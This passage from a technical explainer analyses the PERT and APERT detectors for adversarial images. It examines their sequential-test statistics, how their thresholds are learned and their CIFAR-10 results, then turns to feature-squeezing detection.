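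A true SPRT with these thresholds would raise an alarm before making any copies of the image, because its ratio starts at 1, which is already above the 0.04 threshold. APERT avoids this only because it makes its first comparison after the first copy.

The bounds fail because R is not a ratio of probabilities. The false alarm bound depends on a property that Fischer and Ramdas (2024) restate in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*. When the first hypothesis is true (here, that the image is clean), each new observation multiplies a true likelihood ratio by a factor that averages exactly 1. The factor for R never exceeds 0.165, so it cannot average 1.

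The false alarm bound also holds for products whose factors average less than 1, so it applies to APERT's ratio, R. Under the bound, R has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This isn't useful, because R can never reach 20 and a detector with that threshold would never raise an alarm.

Even a correct SPRT needs carefully chosen thresholds, because the ratio usually jumps past a threshold instead of landing on it, and Wald's common formulas ignore this overshoot. As Fischer and Ramdas explain, with α = β = 0.05 the usual thresholds of 19 and 1/19 guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than 10%. Thresholds of 20 and 1/20 keep each rate at or below 5% but require some extra observations. Fischer and Ramdas avoid some of these by enlarging each factor in the ratio as far as possible without letting the ratio overshoot. When their method guards only against false alarms,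 it never stops later than the ordinary test.

A defender who wants a guarantee could apply such a test to label changes, as nMutant does. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) examines a similar problem in randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and uses the most common label. The problem is how few copies are enough to decide whether a label's true share lies above a required level, with at most a chosen probability of error. The paper uses confidence sequences, ranges for the true share that remain valid however often one checks them. A detector could use them to compare an image's label-change rate with a limit. Like nMutant's test, this would control only the probability of misjudging the rate.

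### Whether the reported counts fit the printed rule

The printed rule makes a prediction that we can check. With Q = 0 and ten classes, every alarm must come on the first copy, so the average number of copies before an alarm must be exactly 1. Yadav and colleagues report these averages for each attack:

| Attack | Correct alarms, average copies | False alarms, average copies |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.0 | 1.0 |
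| L-BFGS | 1.0 | 1.02 |
| FGSM | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| PGD | 1.21 | 1.07 |

The numbers are close to the prediction, but five of the eight are above 1. Some alarms therefore came after the first perturbation, which should not happen under the printed rule. The average for detected PGD images was 1.21. If T was 25, as in PERT's runs for the same comparison, between about 1% and 21% of those images set off late alarms, depending on how late the alarms came.

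The program may therefore have differed from the printed rule, possibly by not dividing the distance by K. Two details of the publication suggest this. The printed formula takes the absolute value of the denominator, which is unnecessary if q is always below 1 but necessary if q can reach 1.414. Yadav and colleagues also started the learning with B = 0.5, a threshold no image could cross with the division. Without it, an image would cross on the first copy if the probabilities moved by more than a third, which makes 0.5 a reasonable starting point.

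Without the division, R could rise, and late alarms would be possible. But the factor q/|1 − q| grows without limit as q approaches 1, then falls to about 3.4 at q's maximum of 1.414. A complete reversal from one certain label to another would therefore count as weaker evidence than a somewhat smaller change. Wald's bounds would still not apply, because q would still not be a probability.

The printed rule may be missing a division, and checking the code that Yadav and colleagues released could confirm or refute this guess. Until someone does, the measured results should be read as applying to the program they ran, since a detector built from the printed rule may give different results.

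### Putting a price on errors

Neither version of the rule comes with formulas for A and B, so APERT has to learn them. The difficulty is that it has to keep two error rates within limits while reducing the number of copies. Yadav and colleagues handle this with Lagrange multipliers, which turn each limit into a price. The detector then minimises a single cost:

E[N] + λ₁ × P(false alarm) + λ₂ × P(missed detection).

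The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how heavily errors count relative to making another noisy copy. If λ₁ = 10, a false alarm counts as much as making ten more copies.

Suppose one pair of thresholds needs 2 copies on average, with 5% false alarms and 10% missed detections, while another needs 6 copies, with 4% of each error. With a weight of 10 on both errors, the first pair's total is 2 + 0.5 + 1 = 3.5 and the second's is 6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 6.8, so the first is better because its total is lower. With a weight of 100, the totals are 17 and 14, so the second is better. Raising the weights therefore leads to more careful thresholds, and the aim is to find weights at which both error rates just meet their limits.

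Yadav and colleagues initially set both error penalties to 10 times the penalty for making one copy, so making many copies is rarely worthwhile. *The sequential probability ratio test* notes that a good strategy should seldom take so many observations that their total penalty exceeds that of a wrong decision. PERT makes 25 copies of every image it passes, which would incur two and a half times the penalty for an error.

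### One update of the thresholds

For given penalties, APERT searches for the thresholds with the lowest total penalty, using simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). This method minimises a quantity that one can measure, with some randomness, but cannot write as a formula. The "perturbation" in its name is a small trial change to the thresholds, not the noise in the images.

*An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) explains that the main advantage of the method, SPSA, is that each step needs only two measurements, however many parameters there are. SPSA changes all the parameters at once in random directions, measures the result, then measures again with all the changes reversed. Changing one parameter at a time takes two measurements for each parameter. For a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a wastewater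 plant, SPSA needed 2 measurements per step instead of 824. APERT has only two thresholds, so SPSA reduces the measurements per step from 4 to 2.

Write δ for the size of the trial change, a for the step size, and b₁ and b₂ for random signs, each +1 or −1. For each training image, APERT computes the cost c′ with the thresholds A + δb₁ and B + δb₂, and the cost c″ with A − δb₁ and B − δb₂. It then updates the thresholds:

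A ← A − a × (c′ − c″) / (2δb₁)

B ← B − a × (c′ − c″) / (2δb₂)

Suppose A = 0.002, B = 0.05, δ = 0.001, a = 10⁻⁷ and both prices are 10. The random signs are + for A and − for B. One update then goes as follows:

1. The first trial thresholds are 0.003 and 0.049, and the opposite ones are 0.001 and 0.051.
2. APERT picks a training image. This one is adversarial, and its first noisy copy gives R = 0.05.
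3. With the first thresholds, R is above 0.049, so APERT correctly flags the image after one copy. The cost is c′ = 1.
4. With the opposite thresholds, R is not above 0.051, so APERT makes a second copy. Suppose R falls to 0.0005. This is below 0.001, and APERT passes the image. The cost is two copies plus the price of a missed detection, so c″ = 12.
5. The difference is 1 − 12 = −11, and 11 / (2 × 0.001) = 5,500. Multiplying by a gives a step of 0.00055.
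6. Both thresholds move towards the cheaper setting. A rises to 0.00255 and B falls to 0.04945.

For simplicity, the example assumes that the first copy gives the same R in both trials. In practice, each trial draws its own noise, so the two costs can also differ by chance.

The fall in B makes sense because a lower B caught the image. A rose only because of the random signs, and another draw would have lowered it by the same amount. Over many images, these random moves should cancel, leaving the moves that reduce the cost.

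After each update, APERT brings A and B back into fixed ranges if they have left them. The two ranges do not overlap, so A always stays below B.

### Thresholds of very different sizes

In the example, the step of 0.00055 was about 1% of B but 28% of A. Yadav and colleagues started with A = 10⁻¹⁰ and B = 0.5, which makes B five billion times as large as A. The printed algorithm uses the same δ and a for both.

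No single δ suits both thresholds at these values. If δ is 0.01, which is reasonable for B, the two trials set A to about 0.01 and −0.01. R is never negative, so a negative A means APERT cannot pass an image before making all T copies. The trials then compare two extreme rules and give little information about small changes in A. If δ is closer to 10⁻¹⁰, the two trial values of B are almost identical and will rarely lead to different decisions.

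Spall recommends scaling each parameter's steps separately when the parameters differ greatly in magnitude. APERT could do this by learning the logarithms of A and B, so that each trial multiplies or divides them by the same factor.

The starting value of B creates another problem if the program divided by K. As long as both trial values of B are above 0.165, no image can cross either of them, so B has no effect on the cost. The update still moves B, but in a random direction, because it uses the cost difference caused by A and the noise. B would have to fall below 0.165 by chance before the algorithm could tune it.

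### Adjusting the prices more slowly

After updating the thresholds, APERT tests the same image again and adjusts one of the prices. If the image is clean, it changes the price of false alarms:

- after a false alarm, λ₁ rises by d × (1 − α)
- after a correct pass, λ₁ falls by d × α

Here d is another step size. With α = 0.05, one false alarm raises λ₁ as much as 19 correct passes lower it. On average, λ₁ stays level only when 5% of clean images cause false alarms. Adversarial images change λ₂ in the same way, with missed detections and β in place of false alarms and α. Neither λ₁ nor λ₂ can fall below zero.

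The penalties have to change more slowly than the thresholds, because finding good thresholds for a given pair of penalties takes many images. Yadav and colleagues shrink the thresholds' step size, a, in proportion to 1/t^0.7 and the penalties' step size, d, in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the training images. For d, the count includes only images of the kind that affects the penalty. The ratio of d to a approaches zero, so the penalties are increasingly close to fixed while the thresholds adjust. This method, called two-time-scale stochastic approximation, works like an inner loop for the thresholds and an outer loop for the penalties.

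*Bayesian Sequential Detection with Phase-Distributed Change Time and Nonlinear Penalty* (2010) used SPSA before APERT did, to learn the thresholds of a sequential detector for changes in a stream of data. That study could simulate as many independent measurements as it needed from a probability model, whereas APERT has to use photographs, for which no such model exists.

### What remains unproved

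Yadav and colleagues do not prove that the thresholds and Lagrange multipliers converge to the best values because, they explain, the statistical properties of images are too poorly understood. Their step sizes do meet the standard requirements. For example, δ shrinks as 1/t^0.1 and a²/δ² as 1/t^1.2, so the sum of a²/δ² over all t is finite, as SPSA theory requires.

The doubt is whether the cost function meets the conditions for convergence. Spall lists smoothness near the solution as one of the main conditions. Theory for the two time scales has stricter conditions. *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) treats the search for multipliers as a contest in which one side lowers the cost and the other raises it. It requires the cost function to be strongly convex for the side that lowers it, which roughly means that the function curves upward in every direction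 like a bowl.

*O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (2025) proves that, under a matching condition, the error after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/k. Its constraints are linear equations, whereas APERT's error rates depend on the thresholds in an unknown, nonlinear way. Nobody has shown that APERT's cost function meets these conditions, and it is flat for every B above 0.165, so it isn't bowl-shaped there.

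In Yadav and colleagues' experiments, A, B and both penalty weights settled. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the steps shrink by design, so the values would eventually appear to settle wherever they were.

This effect can be strong for λ₁, the penalty weight on false alarms, which starts at 10. Suppose that d is exactly 1/n for the nth clean image and that the false alarm limit α is 0.05. If APERT saw 25,000 clean images without a false alarm, λ₁ would fall by only 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/25,000), or about 0.54, to 9.46. The learned thresholds would then mostly reflect a starting value that someone had picked by hand. A larger constant in d would let λ₁ change more, but Yadav and colleagues give only the rate at which d shrinks.

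### Learning with the label check switched off

APERT learns its thresholds with Q = 0 and then uses them with Q = 1. Under the printed rule, this affects both thresholds.

With Q = 0 and ten classes, A does not affect which images APERT flags, because only the first copy can cause an alarm. A higher A only lets APERT pass the other images sooner, so the highest value the algorithm allows uses the fewest copies. B alone determines both error rates. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, so a single B cannot normally meet both limits exactly, although the learning is meant to achieve this. If no value of B keeps both rates within their limits, the penalty weight on at least one limit will keep rising.

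With Q = 1, A matters because an image that passes early has fewer chances to change label. The defender must then choose between fewer copies and fewer missed detections, a tradeoff that is absent only in the setting where APERT learns A.

The reported counts again fit this only partly. With Q = 0, clean images that passed took about three copies on average, and missed adversarial images took about six. If the learning had raised A close to B, nearly all of these images would have passed after one copy. The upper limit on A may have been low, the learning may have stopped too early, or the program may have used a different formula for q.

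Yadav and colleagues found that switching to Q = 1 for testing raised the detection rate a lot and the false alarm rate a little. They suggest learning with a slightly lower α to offset the extra false alarms. A more direct solution would be to learn with Q = 1 too, by changing one argument in three lines of the printed algorithm. The learned thresholds would then apply to the detector the defender uses.

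### Adversarial images in the training set

Learning APERT's thresholds requires identifying the attacks it misses, so APERT, unlike PERT, needs training images that the defender knows to be adversarial. In the experiments, half of the training images were adversarial.

This requirement weakens the claim that the method does not depend on the attacker. The learned B depends on how far noise moves the probabilities of the adversarial images in the training set. If those images come from attacks that stop at the decision boundary, B may be too high for images deeper in the wrong class.

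The equal mix also affects the average number of copies, which APERT tries to minimise. Training gives clean and adversarial images equal weight, but if only one image in 1,000 is adversarial in practice, the average depends almost entirely on clean images. The mix does not affect the limits α and β, because each applies to only one kind of image.

A defender could set B from clean images alone by choosing the value that only 5% of them exceed on the first copy. This would set the rate of false alarms from that threshold, but not from the label check, and would leave the rate of missed detections unknown.

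Because there are only two thresholds, a defender could also choose them without SPSA. The values of q do not depend on A or B, so the defender can make T noisy copies of each training image once and record each q and each label change. For 10,000 images and T = 25, this takes 250,000 runs of the classifier on noisy copies. The defender can then compute the error rates and the average number of copies for thousands of pairs of thresholds without running the classifier again, and pick the pair with the lowest average among those that meet both limits. If none of the pairs meets both limits, the defender finds out immediately.

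## What PERT and APERT detected on CIFAR-10, and at what cost

Yadav and colleagues tested both detectors on CIFAR-10 against attackers who did not know that a detector existed. They ran PCA on the 50,000 training images and kept the other 10,000 images for evaluation. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), L-BFGS and Carlini-Wagner, all with full access to the classifier. They left out attacks without that access because those would have taken too much computation.

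Using 25 noisy copies per image, PERT flagged every Carlini-Wagner image and about three quarters of the FGSM and PGD images, with a false alarm rate of 1.9%. APERT detected about as many images at similar false alarm rates, using about a seventh as many copies. These results come from one classifier and fairly few adversarial images.

### Which classifier they used

Yadav and colleagues don't state whether they used the ordinarily trained or the adversarially trained network from Madry and colleagues' contest. They loaded the network from a copy of the contest's code. Ecosyste.ms' *Repos*, an index of open-source code, lists that copy under the research group that develops the attack library Foolbox.

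The network was probably the adversarially trained one. Foolbox's documentation gives the copied repository as an example for a function that downloads "robust models". Yadav and colleagues also attribute the classifier to the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues on training networks to resist attacks. Only the released code could confirm this.

If PERT needs a robust network to work well, the defender loses accuracy on clean images in addition to any false alarms. In the results listed in *free adv train*, a code repository for a faster form of adversarial training, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.0% of clean images correctly and none under a PGD attack. The network that best withstood this attack labelled 46.2% of attacked images correctly, but only 86.0% of clean ones, about nine points fewer than the ordinary network.

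Adversarial training could also explain why PERT's false alarm rate is so low. Adversarially trained networks rely less on the minor components, so adding noise to those components should rarely change the label of a clean image. On an ordinary network, the same noise might cause many more false alarms, and the defender would have to use weaker noise.

The images that fool a robust network may also lie closer to the decision boundary. FGSM, like PGD, often failed against the contest's robust network, which still labelled 55.55% of images correctly when FGSM changed pixels by up to 8/255.

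How far the images crossed the boundary also depends on the attack software. According to *Foolbox* (2017), the paper that introduced the library, its attacks, even FGSM, adjust their own settings to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Yadav and colleagues don't report the size of the adversarial changes or the version of Foolbox, so it is unclear whether they used this search or fixed the step size themselves.

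### How many images they tested

Yadav and colleagues do not report the number of adversarial images either, but their percentages imply it. Four of PERT's detection rates for FGSM are 63.53%, 69.41%, 73.53% and 75.29%, which correspond to 108, 118, 125 and 128 out of 170 images. The PGD rates fit 169 images and the L-BFGS rates fit 120. The Carlini-Wagner rates fit 170 images in one experiment and 220 in another.

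With 170 images, a detection rate of 75% has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so differences of a few points between settings or attacks could easily be due to chance.

In the tests that varied the number of copies or components, PERT's false alarm rates are all multiples of 0.1%, as they would be with 1,000 clean images. Most of APERT's rates fit much smaller samples. For example, its false alarm rate of 5.88% in the FGSM tests is 10 out of 170, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 10%.

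### PERT with 5 to 25 copies

The table shows how PERT's results changed with T, the maximum number of noisy copies, when the last 1,000 components received noise.

| T | False alarms | FGSM | PGD | L-BFGS | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 63.5% | 65.1% | 92.5% | 98.2% |
| 15 | 1.7% | 69.4% | 67.5% | 93.3% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 1.9% | 73.5% | 71.0% | 95.0% | 99.4% |
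| 25 | 1.9% | 75.3% | 75.1% | 95.0% | 100% |

With five copies, PERT detected about nine in ten of the Carlini-Wagner and L-BFGS images, but it missed a quarter of the FGSM and PGD images even with 25. This difference is expected from a detector that looks for images close to the decision boundary.

More copies helped less than they would have if all the FGSM images had been equally easy to detect. Suppose every noisy copy of every FGSM image had the same chance q of changing the label. A detection rate of 50% after five copies means that (1 − q)⁵ = 0.5, so q is about 13%. The share of missed images would then halve with every five copies, and the detection rate would be

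1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%

after 25 copies. PERT reached only 75.3%. The same calculation for PGD predicts 98%, and PERT reached 75.1%.

Some images must therefore have changed label almost at once, while others hardly ever did. The first five copies revealed 85 of the 170 images, and the next five revealed 23 of the remaining 85, or 27%. Going from 20 copies to 25 revealed only 3 of the remaining 45, or 7%. Even if that 7% rate held for each further five copies, doubling T from 25 to 50 would reveal only about 12 more images and raise the detection rate to about 82%, while nearly doubling the computation for every clean image.

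These missed images lie far from the boundary, at least in the directions that the noise covers. The attack may have pushed them deep into the wrong class, as FGSM does when it takes a fixed step. But if Foolbox searched for the smallest successful change, they should be close to the boundary. In that case, the shortest path back across it may lie mostly in the first 2,072 components, where PERT adds no noise. Measuring each missed image's distance to the boundary would distinguish the two cases. Adding plain noise to every pixel would help only in the second case.

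False alarms follow the same pattern. The rate rose only from 1.2% at T = 5 to 1.9% at T = 25, but would have reached 5.9% if all clean images had been equally likely to cause one. A few clean images near a boundary seem to cause most of the false alarms, within the first few copies. Making more copies therefore adds few false alarms and mainly takes more time.

### How many components should receive noise

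Yadav and colleagues also varied C, the number of minor components that receive noise. The table shows results for the two harder attacks at T = 10, with APERT's label check switched on. APERT's false alarm rates, in brackets, come from a separate test for each attack.

| C | PERT, false alarms | PERT, FGSM | PERT, PGD | APERT, FGSM | APERT, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.2% | 58.2% | 57.4% | 62.4% (2.9%) | 63.9% (2.4%) |
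| 1,000 | 1.5% | 69.4% | 61.0% | 80.0% (4.7%) | 77.5% (5.9%) |
| 1,500 | 2.1% | 64.1% | 61.5% | 94.7% (5.9%) | about 88% (7.1%) |

PERT's detection rate for FGSM was highest at C = 1,000, and Yadav and colleagues concluded that there is a best value of C.

The evidence for a best number of components is weak. At T = 10, going from 1,000 to 1,500 components lowered the number of detected FGSM images from 118 to 109. But in the previous table, PERT detected only 108 with T = 10 and C = 1,000. Two runs with the same settings thus differed by ten images, more than the nine-image drop after the supposed peak. The peak also appears at T = 20, but the drop there is only five images.

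Their proposed reason, that noise along too many components disturbs the picture's content, is also doubtful. Such a disturbance should change the labels of more clean and adversarial images, which would explain the extra false alarms but not a fall in detection. If the boundary near an image is flat, adding noise along more components can only make a copy more likely to cross it.

Detection rates for the other attacks also differed between the two tables at the same settings. At T = 20 and C = 1,000, PERT detected 99.4% of Carlini-Wagner images in one table and 95.9% in the other, probably because the samples differed. For PGD at T = 10, the rates were 65.1% and 61.0%.

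APERT's results show a much clearer trend. Raising C from 500 to 1,500 increased its FGSM detection rate from 62% (106 images) to 95% (161 images), an increase far too large to be chance. The false alarm rate doubled from 2.9% to 5.9%, but this is a rise from 5 clean images to 10, so the size of the increase is very uncertain.

This increase suggests that a defender should use at least 1,500 components with APERT. Yadav and colleagues reported no results for more components, so the detection rate may not have peaked. But adding components may also raise the false alarm rate steeply. In the L-BFGS tests at T = 20, raising C from 500 to 1,500 increased the false alarm rate from 2.5% to 15%, but the detection rate only from 90.8% to 96.7%.

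Doubling T from 10 to 20 barely changed APERT's detection rates. At C = 1,000, the rate went from 80.0% to 79.4% for FGSM and from 77.5% to 79.9% for PGD. APERT usually stops long before the tenth copy, so it rarely uses the extra copies that a higher limit allows.

### PERT and APERT at similar false alarm rates

To compare the detectors fairly, Yadav and colleagues adjusted the settings until the false alarm rates were close. The table gives each detection rate with the false alarm rate in brackets. The last two columns show APERT with its label check on (Q = 1) and off (Q = 0).

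| Attack | PERT | APERT, Q = 1 | APERT, Q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.1% (4.6%) | 98.1% (5.1%) | 84.1% (5.5%) |
| L-BFGS | 96.3% (4.9%) | 94.4% (5.2%) | 80.6% (6.0%) |
| FGSM | 79.3% (5.4%) | 87.6% (5.9%) | 65.3% (6.5%) |
| PGD | 84.0% (4.0%) | 84.5% (4.5%) | 65.5% (5.1%) |

The label check is worth having. Without it, APERT detected 14 to 22 percentage points fewer adversarial images and still raised slightly more false alarms.

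With the check on, APERT was about as good as PERT. Its only sizeable lead was 8.3 points on FGSM, which is barely outside the margin of error if each detector was tested on about 170 images. APERT also had a small advantage because its false alarm rate was about half a point higher in every row. Yadav and colleagues also compared whole ROC curves and found that APERT was better than PERT or almost equal at the same false alarm rate, but they did not report the areas under the curves.

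PERT's false alarm rate was higher here than in the earlier tables, where it never exceeded 2.5%. Yadav and colleagues do not say which setting they changed, but stronger noise would have this effect. The change raised PERT's PGD detection rate from 75.1% to 84.0% and more than doubled its false alarms.

The false alarm rate also varies with the attack, which is odd because false alarms are measured only on clean images. Either the clean samples differed between tests, or Yadav and colleagues tuned the detectors separately for each attack. Separate tuning would be a problem for a real defender, who has to choose one set of thresholds before knowing which attack will come. Training a single APERT on a mixture of attacks and testing it on all four would give a better idea of its performance in use.

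### Copies and seconds per image

APERT's main advantage is that it requires less computation. The table shows the average number of noisy copies and the average time per image in tests where half the images were adversarial. The tests used at most 25 copies per image, with noise on 1,000 components.

| Attack | Copies, PERT | Copies, APERT (Q = 1) | Copies, APERT (Q = 0) | Seconds, PERT | Seconds, APERT (Q = 1) | Seconds, APERT (Q = 0) |
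|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 13.3 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 4.13 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| L-BFGS | 13.5 | 2.19 | 2.19 | 4.79 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| FGSM | 15.5 | 2.14 | 2.56 | 4.64 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| PGD | 14.5 | 2.20 | 2.57 | 4.42 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

PERT is slow mainly because it used all 25 copies before passing an image, and it passed about 95% of the clean images. APERT passed clean images after 2.4 to 3.4 copies on average. PERT also used 25 copies on every adversarial image it missed, while APERT used 4 to 5.5 on those it missed.

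The even mix of clean and adversarial images makes PERT appear to need less computation than it would in use. If nearly every incoming image were clean, PERT with the FGSM settings would need about 24 copies per image instead of 15.5, and APERT about 2.9 instead of 2.14. At the speeds in the table, PERT would take about 7 seconds per image and APERT about 0.8.

Neither detector is fast enough for a moving car, but Yadav and colleagues ran the tests on only a single 2.3 GHz processor core, where one run of the classifier took roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A graphics processor would be much faster and could classify all 25 of PERT's copies in one batch, since no copy depends on the result of another. Batching would probably shrink the difference in waiting time between the two, though PERT would still do far more computation.

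Most of APERT's detections need only one copy. It flagged FGSM images after 1.07 copies on average, so at least 93% of those detections came on the first copy. PERT, which flags an image only after the label changes, needed 4.97 copies on average for the FGSM images it detected.

Going by these figures, a defender could stop after one copy and still catch at least 81% of the FGSM images. Wu, Arora and colleagues at Visa Research have since designed a detector that uses a single copy. It applies one random perturbation to the image and examines the directions of the gradients that an attacker would follow from there. Unlike PERT, it requires access to the classifier's gradients.

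PERT needed only 1.19 noisy copies on average to detect a Carlini-Wagner image, so most copies must have changed label. If the decision boundary near such an image were flat, at most half of the copies would land on the other side, and the average would be at least 2. The wrong label therefore probably covers only a small pocket around many of these images.

### The Gaussian-process baseline

Yadav and colleagues compared their detectors with one that makes no noisy copies, described in *Adversarial Detection with Gaussian Process Regression-based Detector* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2019). It uses only the classifier's output for the original image, which on CIFAR-10 is a list of ten numbers. When an image lies close to a boundary between classes, the two leading classes tend to have similar probabilities, and the detector learns to recognise this from examples.

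It learns by Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value for a new image from the values of similar training images. Lee and colleagues used 300 clean and 300 adversarial images. They measured the similarity of two output lists x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = v · exp( −‖x − x′‖² / (2ℓ²) ),

where v is a variance and ℓ a length scale. Similarity falls quickly once the distance between the lists exceeds ℓ. Yadav and colleagues started from v = 1 and ℓ = 0.01 and then let an optimiser adjust the values. With the starting values, two lists 0.01 apart have a similarity of 0.61, and two lists 0.05 apart have a similarity of about 0.000004.

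PERT and APERT had clearly better ROC curves than this baseline for all four attacks. The baseline was faster, at 0.26 to 0.28 seconds per image, because it runs the classifier only once. APERT took more than twice as long, although Yadav and colleagues call its running time slightly longer.

The baseline looks better against one attack in the original experiments. Lee and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a different network, a 32-layer ResNet that labelled 91.4% of clean images correctly. The average L2 size of each attack's changes partly explains the results.

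| Attack | Average L2 size | Share of images judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.08 | 97.9% |
| DeepFool | 0.11 | 97.9% |
| Basic iterative method | 0.97 | 50.4% |
| FGSM | 1.94 | 76.9% |
| JSMA | 3.88 | 94.9% |

These shares count both clean and adversarial images. The comparable figure for PERT against Carlini-Wagner, on an equal mix, is 96.3%, the average of the 97.1% of adversarial images it detected and the 95.4% of clean images it passed. The baseline did at least as well in its own test. Its poor results against the same attack in Yadav and colleagues' experiments may therefore have more to do with the network. Adversarially trained networks tend to make less confident predictions on clean images, so two similar probabilities would no longer indicate an attack.

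Results on the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD, are better evidence for using noisy copies, because the baseline did no better than guessing against it. An image deep inside the wrong class can receive a confident label, and its output list then looks like that of a clean image. PERT's comparable figure for PGD is 90%. The networks and probably the attack sizes were different, so this comparison is only suggestive, but noise seems to reveal information missing from the original output.

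### The comparison with nMutant

Yadav and colleagues also claim to outperform nMutant. They took its CIFAR-10 detection rates, 56.7% for Carlini-Wagner and 72.9% for FGSM, from the paper by Wang and colleagues and did not run nMutant on their own images. Wang and colleagues used a different classifier and made their adversarial images with a different attack library, Cleverhans.

With 25 copies, PERT detected 128 of 170 FGSM images (75.3%), while nMutant detected 94 of 129 (72.9%). The difference of 2.4 points has a margin of error of about 10 points, so it is too small to show that PERT is better. With 15 copies or fewer, PERT's rate was lower than nMutant's.

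For Carlini-Wagner attacks, the gap is more than 40 points at a similar false alarm rate of about 2%. Chance cannot explain this gap, but differences between the classifiers might. Weak noise changed the labels of clean images so often on Wang and colleagues' network that PERT would have flagged most of those images, unless minor-component noise affected them far less. Testing minor-component noise on the same network could show whether it does.

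No other research group appears to have published a replication of PERT or APERT, although Yadav and colleagues released their code. The closest work is by Gupte and colleagues, who removed principal components instead of adding noise to them and also had far more success against Carlini-Wagner than against FGSM. Their result makes the ranking of the attacks more believable, but it does not confirm any of PERT's detection rates.

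### False alarms when attacks are rare

In these experiments, half the images given to APERT were adversarial. Far fewer of the images from a car's camera would be adversarial, so false alarms would far outnumber correct ones.

Take APERT's results for FGSM, with a detection rate of 87.6% and a false alarm rate of 5.9%, and suppose that one image in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 images, APERT would flag about 88 adversarial ones and about 5,900 clean ones, so the share of alarms that are real is

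88 / (88 + 5,900) ≈ 1.5%.

There are about 67 false alarms for every real one. A car that checked ten images a second would have a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average, although they would probably come in bursts because successive images are alike. If the car braked or handed control to a person each time, the detector would be unusable. It could still be useful if an alarm triggered only a quick second check, such as waiting for the next image.

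PERT with its lower false alarm rate does somewhat better. At 75.3% detection and 1.9% false alarms, about 3.8% of its alarms would be for actual attacks, but it would miss a quarter of the attacks instead of an eighth.

For half of APERT's alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09% without loss of detection. The experiments are too small to show whether any setting achieves this. A detector that raised no false alarms on 170 clean images could have a true false alarm rate as high as 1.7%. Ruling out rates above 0.09% would take more than 3,000 clean images with no false alarms, and CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images.

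## Comparing the classifier's answers before and after cleaning the image

PERT and APERT add random noise and rely on some of the noisy copies crossing back over the decision boundary. A detector can instead filter the image to remove as much of the adversarial change as possible, run the classifier on the original and filtered versions, and raise an alarm if the two answers differ greatly. The answer for an adversarial image should move back towards the correct label, while the answer for a clean image should stay about the same. One filtered copy can be enough, and the image does not have to lie close to the boundary if the filter removes enough of the change.

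In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector of this kind from standard image filters. They called the filters squeezers because each one turns many slightly different images into the same image, which leaves an attacker fewer images to choose from.

### Three simple filters

The first filter reduces the number of colour bits. An ordinary greyscale pixel has 8 bits, which allow 256 values. To reduce a value between 0 and 1 to i bits, the filter multiplies it by 2ⁱ − 1, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and divides by 2ⁱ − 1. With one bit, every pixel becomes black or white.

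Rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 suits MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to those values already. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.3, rounding returns it to 0. This one-bit filter raised the classifier's accuracy from 0% to 100% on images from the L-infinity version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, and lowered accuracy on clean digits only from 99.43% to 99.33%.

Colour photographs are different because their pixel values are spread out. Rounding to four bits leaves 16 levels, 17/255 apart. Suppose an attacker raises every value by 8/255 before rounding. A value that started on a level still rounds to that level, but a value that started just below the midpoint between two levels now rounds up instead of down, a change of 17/255. If the values are spread evenly, 8 in every 17 change this way, so the average rise after rounding is still 8/255.

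On average, rounding does not remove the adversarial change from a photograph. Rounding to four-bit colour adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.019 per value and an L2 size of about 1.07 on a CIFAR-10 image. Rounding probably works on photographs much as random noise does, except that an attacker can calculate the result in advance. On CIFAR-10, four-bit colour restored the correct label for 84% of the L2 Carlini-Wagner images and lowered accuracy on clean images from 94.84% to 93.11%.

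The second filter, median smoothing, replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. If a 2 × 2 window contains 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, the two middle values are 0.2 and 0.3, and Xu and colleagues use the larger, so a pixel that an attacker has set to 1.0 becomes 0.3. This works well against attacks that change a few pixels by a large amount, and rounding cannot undo such changes. Median smoothing also blurs fine detail, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images to 89.29%.

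Non-local smoothing, the third filter, searches a larger area for patches that resemble the one around each pixel and averages them. Averaging tends to cancel noise, which differs from patch to patch, but keeps edges that the patches share.

A filter alone is a poor defence. An attacker could set every pixel to 0.49 or 0.51, which looks like plain grey to a person, and the one-bit filter, which rounds each pixel to black or white, would turn the image into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the classifier's answers before and after filtering exposes this trick, because the classifier would receive a grey image the first time and a clear picture the second.

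### Measuring the disagreement

The detector's score is the L1 distance between the classifier's probabilities for the original, p, and for the filtered copy, p′:

score = |p₁ − p′₁| + |p₂ − p′₂| + … + |p_K − p′_K|.

The score is the sum of the absolute changes in each class's probability after filtering. It ranges from 0 to 2 and is twice the amount of probability that has moved between classes. If the classifier gives 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog before filtering, and 0.3 and 0.7 afterwards, the score is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. When the detector uses several filters, it takes the highest of their scores.

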